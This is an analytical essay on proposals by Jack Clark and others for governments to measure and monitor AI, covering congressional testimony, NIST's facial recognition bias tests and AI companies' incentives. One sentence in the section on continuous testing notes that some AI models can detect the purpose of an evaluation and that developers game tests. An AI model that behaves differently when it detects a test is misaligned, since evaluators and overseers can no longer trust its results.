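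The first of Brockman's two recommendations was to invest more in finding out how advanced the field was, how quickly it was speeding up and what might slow it down. He presented this as an alternative both to panic about artificial general intelligence and to other experts' assurances that it was too far off to worry about. He said OpenAI was helping to develop the AI Index and wanted to use that experience to recommend how policymakers could measure AI's effects on society. He offered to help governments set up their own measurement projects but did not say which agency should run one or what it would cost.

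Brockman's second recommendation was to lay the foundations for international coordination, and he thought measurement was the most practical place to start. He expected that if each government had a team measuring AI, the teams would want to talk to their counterparts abroad, make their methods compatible and develop global standards. That is plausible for specialists who need comparable numbers, but a government may prefer to keep its numbers to itself if they show which country is ahead. Brockman was worried about a military arms race in AI, and although his plan would be most useful then, it would also be least likely to work.

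Clark testified to the full Science Committee on 26 June 2019, exactly a year after Brockman, and again mentioned his work on the AI Index. In 2018 Clark had wanted NIST to be the government's main agency for measuring AI. In 2019 OpenAI also asked for it to provide shared computing clusters.

### The AI Index workshop and its six problems

On 30 October 2019 the AI Index brought more than 150 experts to Stanford for a workshop on measuring AI, with over 40 presentations. They included people from the International Monetary Fund, the European Commission and the government of Singapore. The published participant list includes one person from a US federal agency (the National Science Foundation) and nobody from NIST.

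*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarised the workshop the following September. OpenAI was one of the AI Index's six sponsors, and Deep Ganguli, who later joined Anthropic, commented on the draft. The paper identifies six central problems. Its descriptions of the obstacles give a fair idea of which problems money could solve, though it does not specify them.

| Problem | Main obstacle | Would better funding solve it? |
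| --- | --- | --- |
| Defining AI | Organisations draw the boundary in different places | No, they would have to agree on a definition |
| Measuring technical progress | A high score can overstate what a system can do, and researchers abandon old tests for harder ones | Partly, by paying for more and better tests |
| Using data on research papers | There are too many papers to sort by hand | Mostly, once there is a definition of AI |
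| Measuring economic effects, especially on jobs | Statistical agencies do not regularly collect the data, and the effects take years to appear | Partly, by paying for surveys |
| Measuring effects on society, such as on human rights | Few records show who uses AI for what, and important effects are hard to count | Partly, by paying for better records |
| Measuring the risks of systems in use | Good metrics are scarce, and some of the information is secret | Partly, but governments would also need access |

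Two speakers gave examples of how much AI measurements depend on definitions. Michael Page of CSET, who had studied US government spending on AI, warned that agencies might relabel existing programmes as AI, which would make the growth in spending look larger than it was. Yoan Mantha of Element AI had counted AI specialists in two ways. About 22,400 people had published at the leading conferences in 2018, but 36,524 qualified as specialists based on their own LinkedIn profiles. A bigger budget would make both counts more accurate, but officials would still have to decide which one to use.

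Christopher Potts of Stanford explained why test scores can mislead. Researchers claimed "human-level" performance for language systems that had only matched people on one narrow test. If somebody typed "Father Chrostmas is also known as", a system might well fail to finish the sentence, while a person would ignore the spelling mistake and write "Santa Claus". Potts wanted more tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. Money can pay for those, but each new test makes it harder to compare today's systems with those of ten years ago, and governments need that comparison to monitor a trend.

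An agency could have got the most for its money by funding data on research papers. Bibliometric analysis, the counting and mapping of papers to see who works on what, was already well advanced. A Microsoft database covered more than 230 million publications, and the publisher Elsevier had trained software to identify publications about AI. Much of the remaining work was labelling, such as sorting papers by branch of AI.

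Economic effects are harder to measure. Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania said that statistical agencies did not regularly collect data on the skills, software and management practices that companies need to use AI. A government could collect that data with a survey, but companies also take years to reorganise around a new technology, and the resulting productivity gains cannot be measured until they happen.

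Secrecy was the main obstacle to measuring some of the risks. Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that governments classify information about fully autonomous weapons, so outsiders have to rely on sources such as news reports and company websites. Clark had met the same obstacle with self-driving cars, but here governments were keeping the secrets.

The AI Index had also tried forecasting, which Clark had asked federal agencies to do. It ran a year-long tournament with the forecasting site Metaculus, in which people made 2,700 predictions on questions meant to be useful to policymakers. Their average Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.146. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The result is encouraging, but many of the questions had no answer yet, and those answered early may have been easier.

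Mishra and colleagues asked governments for little, since they ended almost every talk summary with advice to researchers. But two of the talks connected measurement to decisions. Page and his CSET colleague Dewey Murdick told researchers to link each metric to a policy question, so that people would know why it mattered. Andrew Lohn, then at the RAND Corporation and later a co-author of CSET's compute brief, suggested that military AI systems might need a licence, and a new one if the system or its surroundings changed enough. Test results would then have had a definite consequence, but Lohn also said that the tests were not yet good enough to make licensing easy.

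### The OECD and the British compute review

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has a network of AI experts that developed a framework for classifying AI systems by how they affect public policy. Clark belongs to this network and to the OECD's expert group on compute, according to the OECD's page *Jack Clark*. In February 2021 the OECD presented a draft of the framework with four dimensions and asked for comments. It also introduced a framework for understanding AI's effects on the labour market.

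A government using the framework would have had to sort AI systems by the OECD's categories instead of its own. Two countries that did this could have compared their systems even if they disagreed on other questions, such as what AI is. It is unclear how much Clark contributed to the framework or what the compute group achieved.

The OECD's work resembles the international coordination Brockman had hoped for in 2018, but he had expected national measurement teams to seek each other out. Instead, the OECD assembled the experts when most governments had no such team. Clark and Whittlestone were still arguing for national teams in their paper that August.

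In 2022 Clark also gave evidence to the Future of Compute review, a British government study of the country's need for computing power. He and Jared Mueller, a colleague at Anthropic, prepared the evidence with Whittlestone and two Cambridge researchers (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), in *Future of compute review*). By then he was advising at least two governments on compute.

### The Senate testimony, September 2022

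On 29 September 2022 Clark testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on American leadership in new computing technologies. Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which supports chip manufacturing and scientific research and gives NIST the task of building testbeds for AI. A testbed is a shared set of computers, data and tests for trying out a system before relying on it.

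Clark asked the senators to fund the Act in full and to spend more on measuring and monitoring AI in the United States and abroad. He also asked them to support the NAIRR, the proposed national resource for AI researchers, so that academics could run experiments close to those of the leading companies. He wanted more tools for checking whether AI systems are safe and work as intended.

Clark suggested that NIST could send out teams to find where industry and universities most needed new tests, and then write them. There was a good precedent in *Gender Shades*, a study by outside researchers that found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition systems. It led NIST to update its regular test of such systems to show how they performed for different groups of people. Since 2018, Clark had wanted governments to make repeated measurements of this kind.

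These requests were much closer than the earlier ones to his own advice on Twitter that August to be "wildly specific". Congress had already chosen the agency and passed the law, and only had to provide the money. He also chose examples to suit his audience, naming the ports of Gulfport and Seattle, in the home states of the committee's senior Republican and its chair, as places that would benefit from local testing.

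Clark's main argument for monitoring was competition with China. He said the United States needed to know whether it was in the lead and, if not, who was. His own figures, mostly from the AI Index, were mixed. In 2021 China published over 60% more AI papers than the United States and filed 51% of the world's AI patents. But American papers received about twice China's share of conference citations, and the United States still led in patents granted. Clark concluded that the two countries were at roughly the same point.

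His strongest example was Huawei's replication of GPT-3. OpenAI described the model in May 2020, and the Chinese company published the first public replication eleven months later. This was evidence against the view that American companies had a lead of several years, but finding it required somebody to read Chinese research as it came out.

Another of Clark's figures was out of date. He told the senators that the compute used in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold between the early 2010s and "today". That number came from OpenAI's 2018 study, and CSET's brief had since put the growth at about twice as much. Clark's statement was still true because he said "more than", but even the leading advocate of monitoring was relying on an old measurement.

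Apart from a few changes, an Anthropic model wrote the conclusion of his written testimony, including its support for full funding. According to the official Senate record, he ended his spoken statement by telling the senators that an AI had written the last few sentences. This probably gave them a better idea of what AI could do than the patent figures did.

The money does not seem to have settled the matter, since Anthropic was still proposing more funding for NIST in 2023.

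### From cars and robots to general-purpose models

Clark recommended NIST and drew on the AI Index in both 2018 and 2022. Under both Brockman's and Clark's proposals, the government would pay for the measurements, tests or computers, and AI companies could choose whether to take part. In 2022, Clark compared his proposed system of tests to the safety standards that give people confidence in cars, food and drugs. Manufacturers have to meet many of those standards before they can sell their products, but Clark did not propose requiring AI companies to pass a test.

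His priorities for measurement did change. In 2018 he talked about cars, robots, hospitals and jobs. By 2022 he was mostly concerned with general-purpose models, which cost up to tens of millions of dollars to train and came from a small number of mainly private developers, including Anthropic. The secrecy problem therefore now involved his own industry. He acknowledged that most companies decided in private how to test their systems and which experiments to allow, and he wanted universities and NIST to work on such questions in public, using models built on the NAIRR. Outsiders could then have studied models of the same general kind as Anthropic's without having access to Anthropic's own.

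The purpose of measuring other countries also shifted. Brockman had hoped it would bring governments together, while Clark was later concerned with who was winning. Part of the shift reflects differences between the two men and their audiences, since Clark had already told the House in 2018 that measurement would help America lead.

Clark was also more open to regulation by 2022. In 2018 he had hoped that shared norms would make reactive regulation unnecessary. In 2022 he told the senators that the NAIRR, which Congress had not yet built, might help to identify "smart, lightweight regulations" for increasingly powerful models. He did not say what those regulations might be.

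## The 2021 case for government monitoring of AI

Clark had given Congress parts of his argument for measuring AI, and in August 2021 he and Whittlestone published it in full. They wrote for governments in general, so they did not propose a particular bill or budget. They wanted states to track AI much as statistics offices track prices.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies develop and release AI systems faster than governments can respond with their usual ways of making rules.
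2. Governments lack detailed, up-to-date information about AI, and this causes many of their difficulties with it or makes them worse.
3. AI researchers and companies already produce a lot of usable data, such as test scores and research papers.
4. Governments should therefore build their own capacity to collect this data, analyse it and use it in policy.

To support the claim about speed, Whittlestone and Clark cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that point nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. Monitoring might let officials discover the harm sooner, though it would not make an established technology easier to change.

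The claim that governments lacked information about AI relies partly on comparisons with other areas of policy. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, and they used medical data to respond to COVID-19. They had no similar regular figures for AI.

There was good evidence that usable data existed. AI researchers were already publishing papers and test scores, and there were measures for the quality of synthetic images. Whittlestone and Clark thought some progress was even predictable, much as Moore's Law had let officials estimate how much computation a given sum would buy in a particular year.

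The conclusion also depends on governments acting on what they learn, which was the weak point of the compute graph too. Whittlestone and Clark expected better information to speed up regulation and to let officials intervene earlier and "with a lighter touch than regulation", but they gave little evidence for this.

### What to measure, and what for

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement from monitoring because officials need them for different purposes. An official deciding whether to buy a speech-recognition system needs one good test of how well it recognises speech in regional accents. For those responsible for AI policy, the same test has to be repeated every few months to show how performance is changing. A government could also compare trends across several tests, and put more money into defence if AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools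 for defending them.

"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" suggested monitoring both AI systems already in use and new capabilities emerging from research. For systems in use, a government would look for bias, unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions and potential for misuse. For new capabilities, it would track which fields researchers were working on, how fast test scores were rising, and how much compute, data and money was going into the work. These inputs are worth tracking because they can change before the results do. In computer vision, for example, companies had gone from training on millions of images to billions.

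The paper lists six uses for the results. Most of them need something besides information, which the last column of the table adds.

| Use | Example | What else a government would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking whether systems comply with regulation | Repeating a bias test after a company updates its product | A law that sets a limit, and a penalty for exceeding it |
| Ranking systems in public | A fairness index, or an energy label like those on appliances | Buyers who care about the ranking |
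| Assessing the effects of systems more rigorously | Common measures of safety and fairness for the EU's required assessments | A rule that makes companies carry out the assessments |
| Comparing countries | Finding fields in which a country leads or has fallen behind | Comparable data from abroad |
| Directing research funding | Finding fields with many papers but little progress | A research budget |
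| Early warning | Noticing who is using very large amounts of compute | Somebody with the authority to respond |

The EU's draft AI Act, then four months old, showed most clearly why common measures were needed. It would require companies to assess high-risk systems, but nobody had agreed on what an assessment should involve. Whittlestone and Clark warned that if governments stayed out of the discussion, industry would write the standards and then "mark their own work".

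### Why governments should do the work themselves

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the central work of monitoring AI themselves rather than buy the information from universities or consultancies. Officials who chose the questions would get results relevant to the decisions they had to make. The work would train public employees to analyse advanced technology, and they could then advise other departments. The government could also reuse its datasets and search tools when its concerns changed, and it would depend less on outsiders.

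A robotics competition run by Amazon shows the risk of governments depending on outsiders to measure AI progress. From 2015 to 2017, the company held contests that tested how well robots could pick up items and stow them on shelves, a real industrial task. Amazon then ended the series because, as Whittlestone and Clark understood it, progress had been slower than the company had hoped. That made sense for Amazon, but a government worried about jobs or military robots would have wanted the tests to continue, since even slow progress would have been worth knowing about.

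Whittlestone and Clark accepted that universities and companies could do some of the specialised work, as long as the government set the objectives and kept the main datasets, search tools and indexes. They thought public expertise could also grow in bodies closely tied to government, such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory. They did not explain how a government would recruit people whom AI companies also wanted to hire, probably at much higher salaries.

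In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark also start from the problem that legislatures and regulators lack specialised knowledge, but they propose that governments make AI companies buy regulatory services from private regulators. This would leave much of the expertise outside the state.

### Gender Shades and the NIST test

The paper's main example is software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft's research division tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female.

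Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing collections of test photographs and found both unbalanced. In one, which NIST had released in 2015, only 102 of the 500 people had darker skin. A product tested on such a collection could do badly on darker-skinned women and still get an excellent overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They chose these countries because their parliaments included many women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the three darkest types together.

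They then calculated error rates separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within about seven months.

Whittlestone and Clark wrongly included Amazon among the companies this audit covered. Amazon's product was part of a later study by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Whittlestone and Clark also cited Gender Shades as proof that government measurement helps academics, because it had built on a NIST dataset. This gave NIST too much credit, since Buolamwini and Gebru had found its dataset skewed and made their own.

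NIST's test was far larger. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, published in December 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

These algorithms recognise people instead of guessing their gender. Each one scores how similar the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Operators usually set one threshold for everybody, so if pairs of strangers in one group tend to score higher than pairs in another, the system will wrongly match people in the first group more often. Such an error, called a false positive, could let an intruder into an office or put an innocent person on a list of suspects in a police search.

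Grother and colleagues found that false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. If a system wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of strangers from one group, a hundredfold difference would mean one in 1,000 pairs from another. On the application photographs, most algorithms made the most false matches among West African, East African and East Asian people and the fewest among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, and a few highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference between groups. False negatives, in which a system fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

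Whittlestone and Clark presented the NIST test as a continuation of Gender Shades, but Gender Shades measured gender classification, while the NIST test measured face recognition. Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited the gender-classification studies as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. Gender Shades and the NIST test both found serious disparities, but nobody could compare their results to find out whether the technology was getting fairer, which is the purpose of monitoring.

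### What continuous testing would add

Whittlestone and Clark described both studies as periodic audits. Gender Shades was a single audit, and they noted that NIST had said only that it might do further studies. They wanted a continuous stream of results because suppliers keep updating their products, and a new version can make different errors from the version an auditor tested.

A government would need a balanced set of photographs that suppliers had not seen, and an ordinary customer account with each supplier. It could repeat the test whenever a new version came out and publish the error rates for each group. If the law limited how much those rates could differ, the testers could notify the regulator as soon as an update pushed a product over the limit, a change that an audit from two years earlier could not detect.

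NIST has since done part of this. Its *FRTE Demographics* page, whose results were last updated in March 2025, lists when each developer submitted an algorithm and the ratio of that algorithm's highest to lowest false-positive rate across groups. Buyers can use it to check whether a supplier's newer algorithms are fairer than its older ones. In a presentation, Grother charted the errors of one American company's algorithms from 2017 to 2026 and described the gains as broad and durable. He also warned about customers who keep using an old algorithm after the supplier has improved it. To catch this, a government would have to find out which algorithms its own agencies use.

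NIST's programme has a bigger gap, because it tests the algorithms that developers choose to submit, which may not be finished products. The Washington Post reported that Amazon submitted nothing in 2019, although it was selling its system to police. The company had said earlier that NIST's test could not easily examine its cloud-based service. Under Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, a government tester could have bought access to that service.

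Suppliers would also concentrate on whatever the government tested. *Saving Face* (2020) reports an audit of facial-analysis products from Microsoft, Amazon and a smaller company, Clarifai, on several tasks. Microsoft's and Amazon's products were most accurate at classifying gender, the task on which earlier auditors had publicly tested them. Clarifai had not faced a public audit on that task, and its results varied notably more between groups. Three companies are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that public testing works best on the exact task and companies auditors choose.

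In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) argue that this is a general problem with governing AI through tests. When developers learn to do well on a test without improving in the way it was meant to encourage, the usual response is to write a better test. They argue that this treats each failure as a fault in one test, when developers now organise all their work around scores. Some AI models can also detect the purpose of an evaluation. A government with a permanent testing team could at least replace its tests regularly, which neither a one-off audit nor a public collection of photographs allows.

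### A pilot project: who controls the compute?

Whittlestone and Clark recommended starting with small projects and listed eight. In one, a government would monitor how much AI compute, talent and data each company or institution controls. The purpose was to find out whom policymakers would need to regulate and where they could intervene.

To monitor compute, the government would need to know roughly how much each developer used to train its systems. It could estimate this from published papers, as OpenAI had done for its 2018 graph. It would also need to know who owned the chips, who rented them, and who made new ones. Papers rarely contain that information, so it would have to come from company accounts, sales data or the companies themselves.

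Suppose a legislature wants developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety tests. If five companies own nearly all the chips, it can write the rule for those five. If hundreds of developers rent chips from three cloud companies, it may be easier to make the cloud companies report their largest customers. If almost all the chips come from one or two factories, the legislature might do better to work through the manufacturers. To choose between these options, it needs to know how control of compute is distributed, which a figure for total compute would not show.

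A science ministry could use the same data to see when experiments were becoming too expensive for academics, the problem OpenAI had raised in 2019. Whittlestone and Clark also hoped that tracking large users of compute would show early which companies were likely to release highly capable systems.

A company's share of compute is difficult to measure because the total includes unpublished training runs. If published runs add up to 10,000 petaflop/s-days and one company is responsible for 6,000 of them, it appears to control 60% of the compute. But if two of its rivals have each finished an unpublished run of 10,000, its real share is 20%, and a government rule based on the published figures would target the wrong company. The project would be least accurate for companies that keep their largest runs secret, which are the companies a regulator would most want to know about.

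### The failure they foresaw, and three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark thought their proposal could fail if a government set up a measurement body that had no connection to the right departments and produced information that did not help with any decision. To avoid this, they proposed starting with a pilot that met a clear policy need and had specific officials who wanted the results. A successful pilot would then build expertise and make it easier to get more funding. They suggested that staff could work in existing agencies, in a new team or department, or in a network of government and university researchers coordinated by a central team.

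The paper ends with three predictions about what would happen over the following years if governments did nothing:

- Companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring to release AI systems that harmed other people, and governments would not have the tools to deal with them.
- The information gap between governments and companies would widen, harmful releases would surprise policymakers, and they would respond with hurried and badly informed laws.
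- Others would fill the gap, most likely companies, which would fund measurement schemes that served their commercial interests more than the public's.

The proper test of these predictions is what governments have done since, but that test is hard to apply because Whittlestone and Clark gave no dates or thresholds. The prediction about private measurement was also fairly safe, because companies including OpenAI were already sponsoring the AI Index. There is no sign, though, that the index served narrow commercial interests.

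The early reception was friendly but small, and none of the coverage tested the paper's argument. Cambridge's CSER announced the paper on 31 August 2021. VentureBeat mostly summarised it in its AI newsletter that week, and introduced Clark as OpenAI's former policy director without mentioning Anthropic. The investor Matt Clifford, who had already commented on a draft, interviewed both authors on his podcast. Ghazi Ahamat, who wrote for a British government advisory body about checking AI systems, had also commented on a draft, so the paper reached at least one person close to government before it came out.

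### Was information what governments lacked?

Facial recognition is a good test of the argument because, by the end of 2019, a US government agency had measured the technology's bias in detail, in a report intended partly for policymakers. Twenty months later, VentureBeat listed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies study and fix biased systems, among the still-stalled federal bills. Several cities and states had meanwhile banned uses of facial recognition. Cities and states have far fewer technical experts than the federal government, so expertise cannot explain why they acted and Congress did not.

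The timing of the companies' decisions also suggests that information was not enough, and that it took a political crisis to make the evidence urgent. In June 2020 Amazon stopped police from using its system for a year, and IBM told Congress that it was leaving the general-purpose facial recognition business, according to Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020). NIST had published its results six months earlier. Since then, a police officer had murdered George Floyd, and public opposition to police surveillance was growing. Measurement still mattered, because campaigners and litigants used the findings of Gender Shades, as the Algorithmic Justice League points out.

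People also drew opposite conclusions from the same data. In January 2020, *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that the NIST data showed the best algorithms were not racist or sexist, because the differences between groups were vanishingly small. The campaign site Privacy SOS took the NIST report as a reason to pause government use of the technology. ITIF was looking at the best algorithms, and Privacy SOS at the industry as a whole. The data could have supported a compromise, such as allowing agencies to buy only algorithms with very small differences. But a compromise would have needed supporters, and people who object to police surveillance would still object if it became more accurate.

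Well-informed officials may also lack the legal power to act on what they know. NIST could report that Amazon had not taken part in its test, but it had no authority to make the company do so. Even for an agency that does regulate, expertise may bring less authority than it used to. For forty years American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as Chevron deference, until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* suggests that the change may hurt AI policy more than other areas, because courts had deferred most on technical questions in fast-moving fields.

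Whittlestone and Clark's case is stronger where governments had already decided to act, because more political will there would have produced more rules that nobody knew how to apply. The European Commission wanted companies to assess high-risk systems, although there was no standard way to do it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) surveyed policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and found significant gaps between what governments wanted to do and what existing technical tools allowed.

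The case for government monitoring also has some historical support. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better measurement drove policy on climate change, food safety and COVID-19 by making problems visible and holding people to account. But the post gives equal weight to falling costs, which made it practical for people to behave better, so measurement alone may not be enough.

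China is harder to interpret. Clark (2022) wrote in his Twitter thread that China had a much better developed approach to AI policy than Europe or the United States, and that it was surprisingly good at regulating synthetic media. He and Whittlestone had used deepfakes, a form of synthetic media, as an example of a technology that caught governments unprepared. Western governments could read much the same research as the Chinese government, which suggests a difference in will or power, but China may also have had more people whose job was to read it.

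A lack of information explains bad rules better than it explains the absence of rules. A sensible limit on bias in facial recognition would have been hard to write without something like NIST's test, but Congress did not pass such a limit even though it had the test.

### What public data cannot show

Whittlestone and Clark argued that the technologies with the greatest effect on society "will not come from nowhere". This was reasonable for whole fields of research. Papers on face recognition and synthetic images appeared for years before the products spread, so an official who counted them would have had time to ask about bias and misuse.

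Public data is much less useful for finding a particular system before its release. A company can train a model, test it and decide how to sell it without publishing anything. By the time a paper or product appears, the company has already made the decisions that a regulator might have wanted to influence. Scaling laws do not solve this problem, because an outsider cannot apply them without knowing how much compute the company used. Even with that information, Ganguli and colleagues found, specific abilities are hard to predict.

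*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Europe's Galileo satellites, which outsiders can monitor much more easily than AI. The EU publishes the format of the satellites' navigation signals, so anyone with a receiver can check how well they are working, and the operator cannot hide the signal without switching off the service. An AI company, by contrast, can stop publishing papers and carry on training models. Monitoring that relies on papers therefore depends on companies' willingness to keep publishing them, and OpenAI had announced in 2018 that it expected to publish less.

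Governments could not fill the gap from their own experience either. Clark wrote in his thread that no Western government had a secret team building very large general models. Whittlestone and Clark accepted that companies might share confidential information about emerging security threats, but otherwise wanted governments to see only what an ordinary customer could. Their proposal would have worked well for tracking products on sale and broad research trends, but would have given little warning of what the leading companies would release next.

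### Clark's Oxford chapter

Clark's chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, *Information Markets and AI Development*, came out online in January 2023. Clark (2023) argues that AI researchers already use measurements to regulate themselves informally. They mainly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for scoring and comparing systems.

Once a field has agreed on a benchmark such as ImageNet, researchers can see which methods work. No law requires them to report their scores, but a claim of progress is hard to sustain without one. When researchers find that a benchmark misses something important, they can build another. The 2021 paper gives two examples based on ImageNet. *ImageNet-A* contains photographs that are unusually difficult for AI systems, and *ImageNet-R* contains cartoons, sculptures and other depictions of familiar things. A system that does well on ImageNet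 but badly on these is less reliable than its ImageNet score suggests.

This kind of self-regulation has limits. A poor benchmark result can embarrass a researcher, but it cannot stop a company from selling the system. Researchers also choose benchmarks for their own purposes, which may have little to do with a government's concerns.

Clark wanted governments to use these measures in policymaking and to steer companies and universities. He recommended that they build infrastructure to monitor AI publications. Whittlestone and Clark had already described how officials might guide funding by comparing the number of papers in each field with its progress on benchmarks. In 2020, for example, computer vision accounted for 31.7% of the AI papers on arXiv. A field with many papers but stagnant scores might need a targeted grant to overcome whatever was holding it back, while one with few papers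 but fast-rising scores might be a cheap opportunity to fund. Officials could also watch for research with security uses, such as software that follows a pedestrian from one camera to the next.

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark predicted that the information gap would widen if states did nothing. In the 2023 chapter, Clark wrote that most governments' capacity to understand AI was already declining. He also thought that benchmarks were becoming irrelevant faster and faster. A publications team would therefore have to keep choosing new ones, and every change would interrupt the series it was monitoring.

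Clark's advice on where to begin had changed too. In 2021, he and Whittlestone told governments to start with a clear policy need and measure whatever it required. In the chapter, he recommended doing more measurement broadly, then coordinating it with demands from regulators and others. This approach is easier to start because nobody has to agree on a decision first, but it could also leave a government with the unconnected measurement body that he and Whittlestone had warned about.

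## Why measurement brought AI companies little conflict

The measurement Clark and Whittlestone proposed would have required very little of AI companies, wherever a government chose to begin. The table lists the main requests from Clark's 2018 testimony and the 2021 paper, with the burden each would have placed on an AI company.

| Request | Disclosure of internal information | Limits on release | Legal liability | Direct expense |
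| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitions | Only what an entrant chooses to show | None | None | The cost of entering, which is voluntary |
| A measuring agency | None requested | None | None | None, since the government pays |
| Publication tracking | None, since the papers are public | None | None | None |
| Testing of products on sale | None beyond what a customer sees | None directly, though a bad score might put a company off | Only where a law sets a standard | The cost of fixing any faults |
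| Compute tracking | None if officials rely on published papers, a lot if they want complete figures | None directly | None directly | Little, unless companies have to report |

Testing AI systems was the request to governments most likely to hurt AI companies. Whittlestone and Clark expected public rankings to discourage companies from releasing harmful systems, because a low rank would bring bad publicity and attention from policymakers. But most of the harms they described came from products that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made, such as Clearview AI's facial recognition and the recommendation systems on YouTube and Facebook. Anthropic was a few months old and had nothing on sale. OpenAI was more exposed because it sold access to GPT-3, a language system. Whittlestone and Clark named two public tests for gender bias that a government could have run on GPT-3.

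Testing makes an existing law more expensive to break. Suppose a law fines companies $10 million for selling a biased product, and regulators catch one offender in twenty. The expected fine is $500,000. If regular testing lets regulators catch half of the offenders, the expected fine rises to $5 million. Without the law, there is no fine, however good the tests are. The United States had no general AI law in 2021, so American companies mostly risked embarrassment from being measured.

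### The eighth footnote

In footnote 8 of their paper, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that they imagined governments studying what was commercially available, with no more information than a standard customer could expect. They were not advocating "privileged access to internal IP" (intellectual property).

They attached this footnote to one question, about how different parts of society were using different types of AI. A customer's view is reasonable for that question, but they worded the restriction to cover measurement in general. A customer's view doesn't suit some of their other aims, such as early warning of highly capable systems. For example, an OpenAI customer could find out what the company charged for a page of GPT-3 text, but not how many chips were training the model's successor.

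Two passages in the paper suggest otherwise. One allows for companies to share confidential information about security threats, which goes well beyond what a customer sees. But the paper did not propose forcing companies to share, and a company might gain from the exchange if, for example, an intelligence agency told it who was trying to steal its models.

The pilot project on who controls compute was meant to show which actors policymakers "will need to regulate". Whittlestone and Clark assumed that somebody would need regulating, and a company founded to build large models was an obvious candidate. A company that cared only about avoiding rules would have been foolish to propose such a project. But the burden on the company was distant and uncertain, because it depended on a rule that nobody had written.

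They hoped for tools with "a lighter touch than regulation," a phrase a trade association might use, but in the same sentence they expected better information to help governments regulate AI more quickly. That sentence could have led executives to expect fewer rules and regulators to expect quicker ones.

### Norms before laws

In 2018 Clark put more faith in norms, meaning a shared sense of what is right and wrong to do with AI. He told Congress that norms already worked. He said that researchers had exposed biases in AI systems, that the operators had usually made substantive changes, and that the research had provided checks and balances "without the need for hard laws". In his spoken statement he asked how to control the technology "without stifling innovation" (official transcript, House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Game Changers*, 2018).

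A company that breaks a norm risks its reputation, but not the fine it could face for breaking a law. But Clark argued that norms could also make later regulation "significantly easier" if the AI community settled on them first, because they could serve as templates for law. This is plausible, since legislators often find it easier to write down what a profession already does. The companies would have helped write the norms, though, and so would have influenced any law based on them.

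Darrell Issa, a Republican from California, pointed out that the United States put strict export controls on satellites and nuclear technology, and asked Clark whether the Commerce Department needed similar authority over AI. Clark called this a question of "existential importance" but said that export controls did not really apply, because AI ran on consumer hardware and was based on maths that people could learn in high school. He recommended norms and the tracking of capabilities instead, but admitted that nobody yet had the right tool.

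OpenAI's own compute graph, published four weeks later, weakened part of that answer. A teenager who had learned the maths still could not have paid for the largest training runs on the graph, so controls on large quantities of advanced chips were at least conceivable.

Issa also asked whether the makers of powerful AI tools had a social responsibility to build in safeguards. Clark said they did, and mentioned the safety research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Neither proposed making this responsibility a legal duty.

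Clark was more willing to discuss regulation when Gerald Connolly, a Democrat from Virginia, asked about cyberattacks. Clark told him that he wanted an agency to measure AI's capabilities and warn people if something bad was coming, so that they could "make the appropriate regulations before harm occurs". He left Congress to decide what those regulations should be.

In 2018, Clark had told the subcommittee he was confident that norms would work. Four years later he was less sure. He wrote in his Twitter thread that norms only work on people who have an incentive to adopt them, such as companies that want to avoid bad publicity, and that the hard problem was how to enforce anything on people who don't care. This was still a comfortable view for a company with a reputation to protect, because it implied that enforcement was needed for others.

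### What the companies gained

Measurement gave the companies a role as expert advisers to government. In 2018 Clark asked for more dialogue between AI researchers, congressional staff and federal agencies, and offered to run a workshop in Washington on how people might misuse AI. In 2022 he wrote that anyone with enough compute can see the kinds of models that will be everywhere in three to five years, and called this a "crazy information asymmetry advantage". Working at an AI company gave him that advantage, so officials who wanted to know what was coming had good reason to consult him.

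A competent measuring agency would have eroded that advantage. This drawback for the companies doesn't fit into the table, and it would have been greatest if the proposal had worked. In the short run, though, an inexperienced agency would probably have needed the companies' advice even more.

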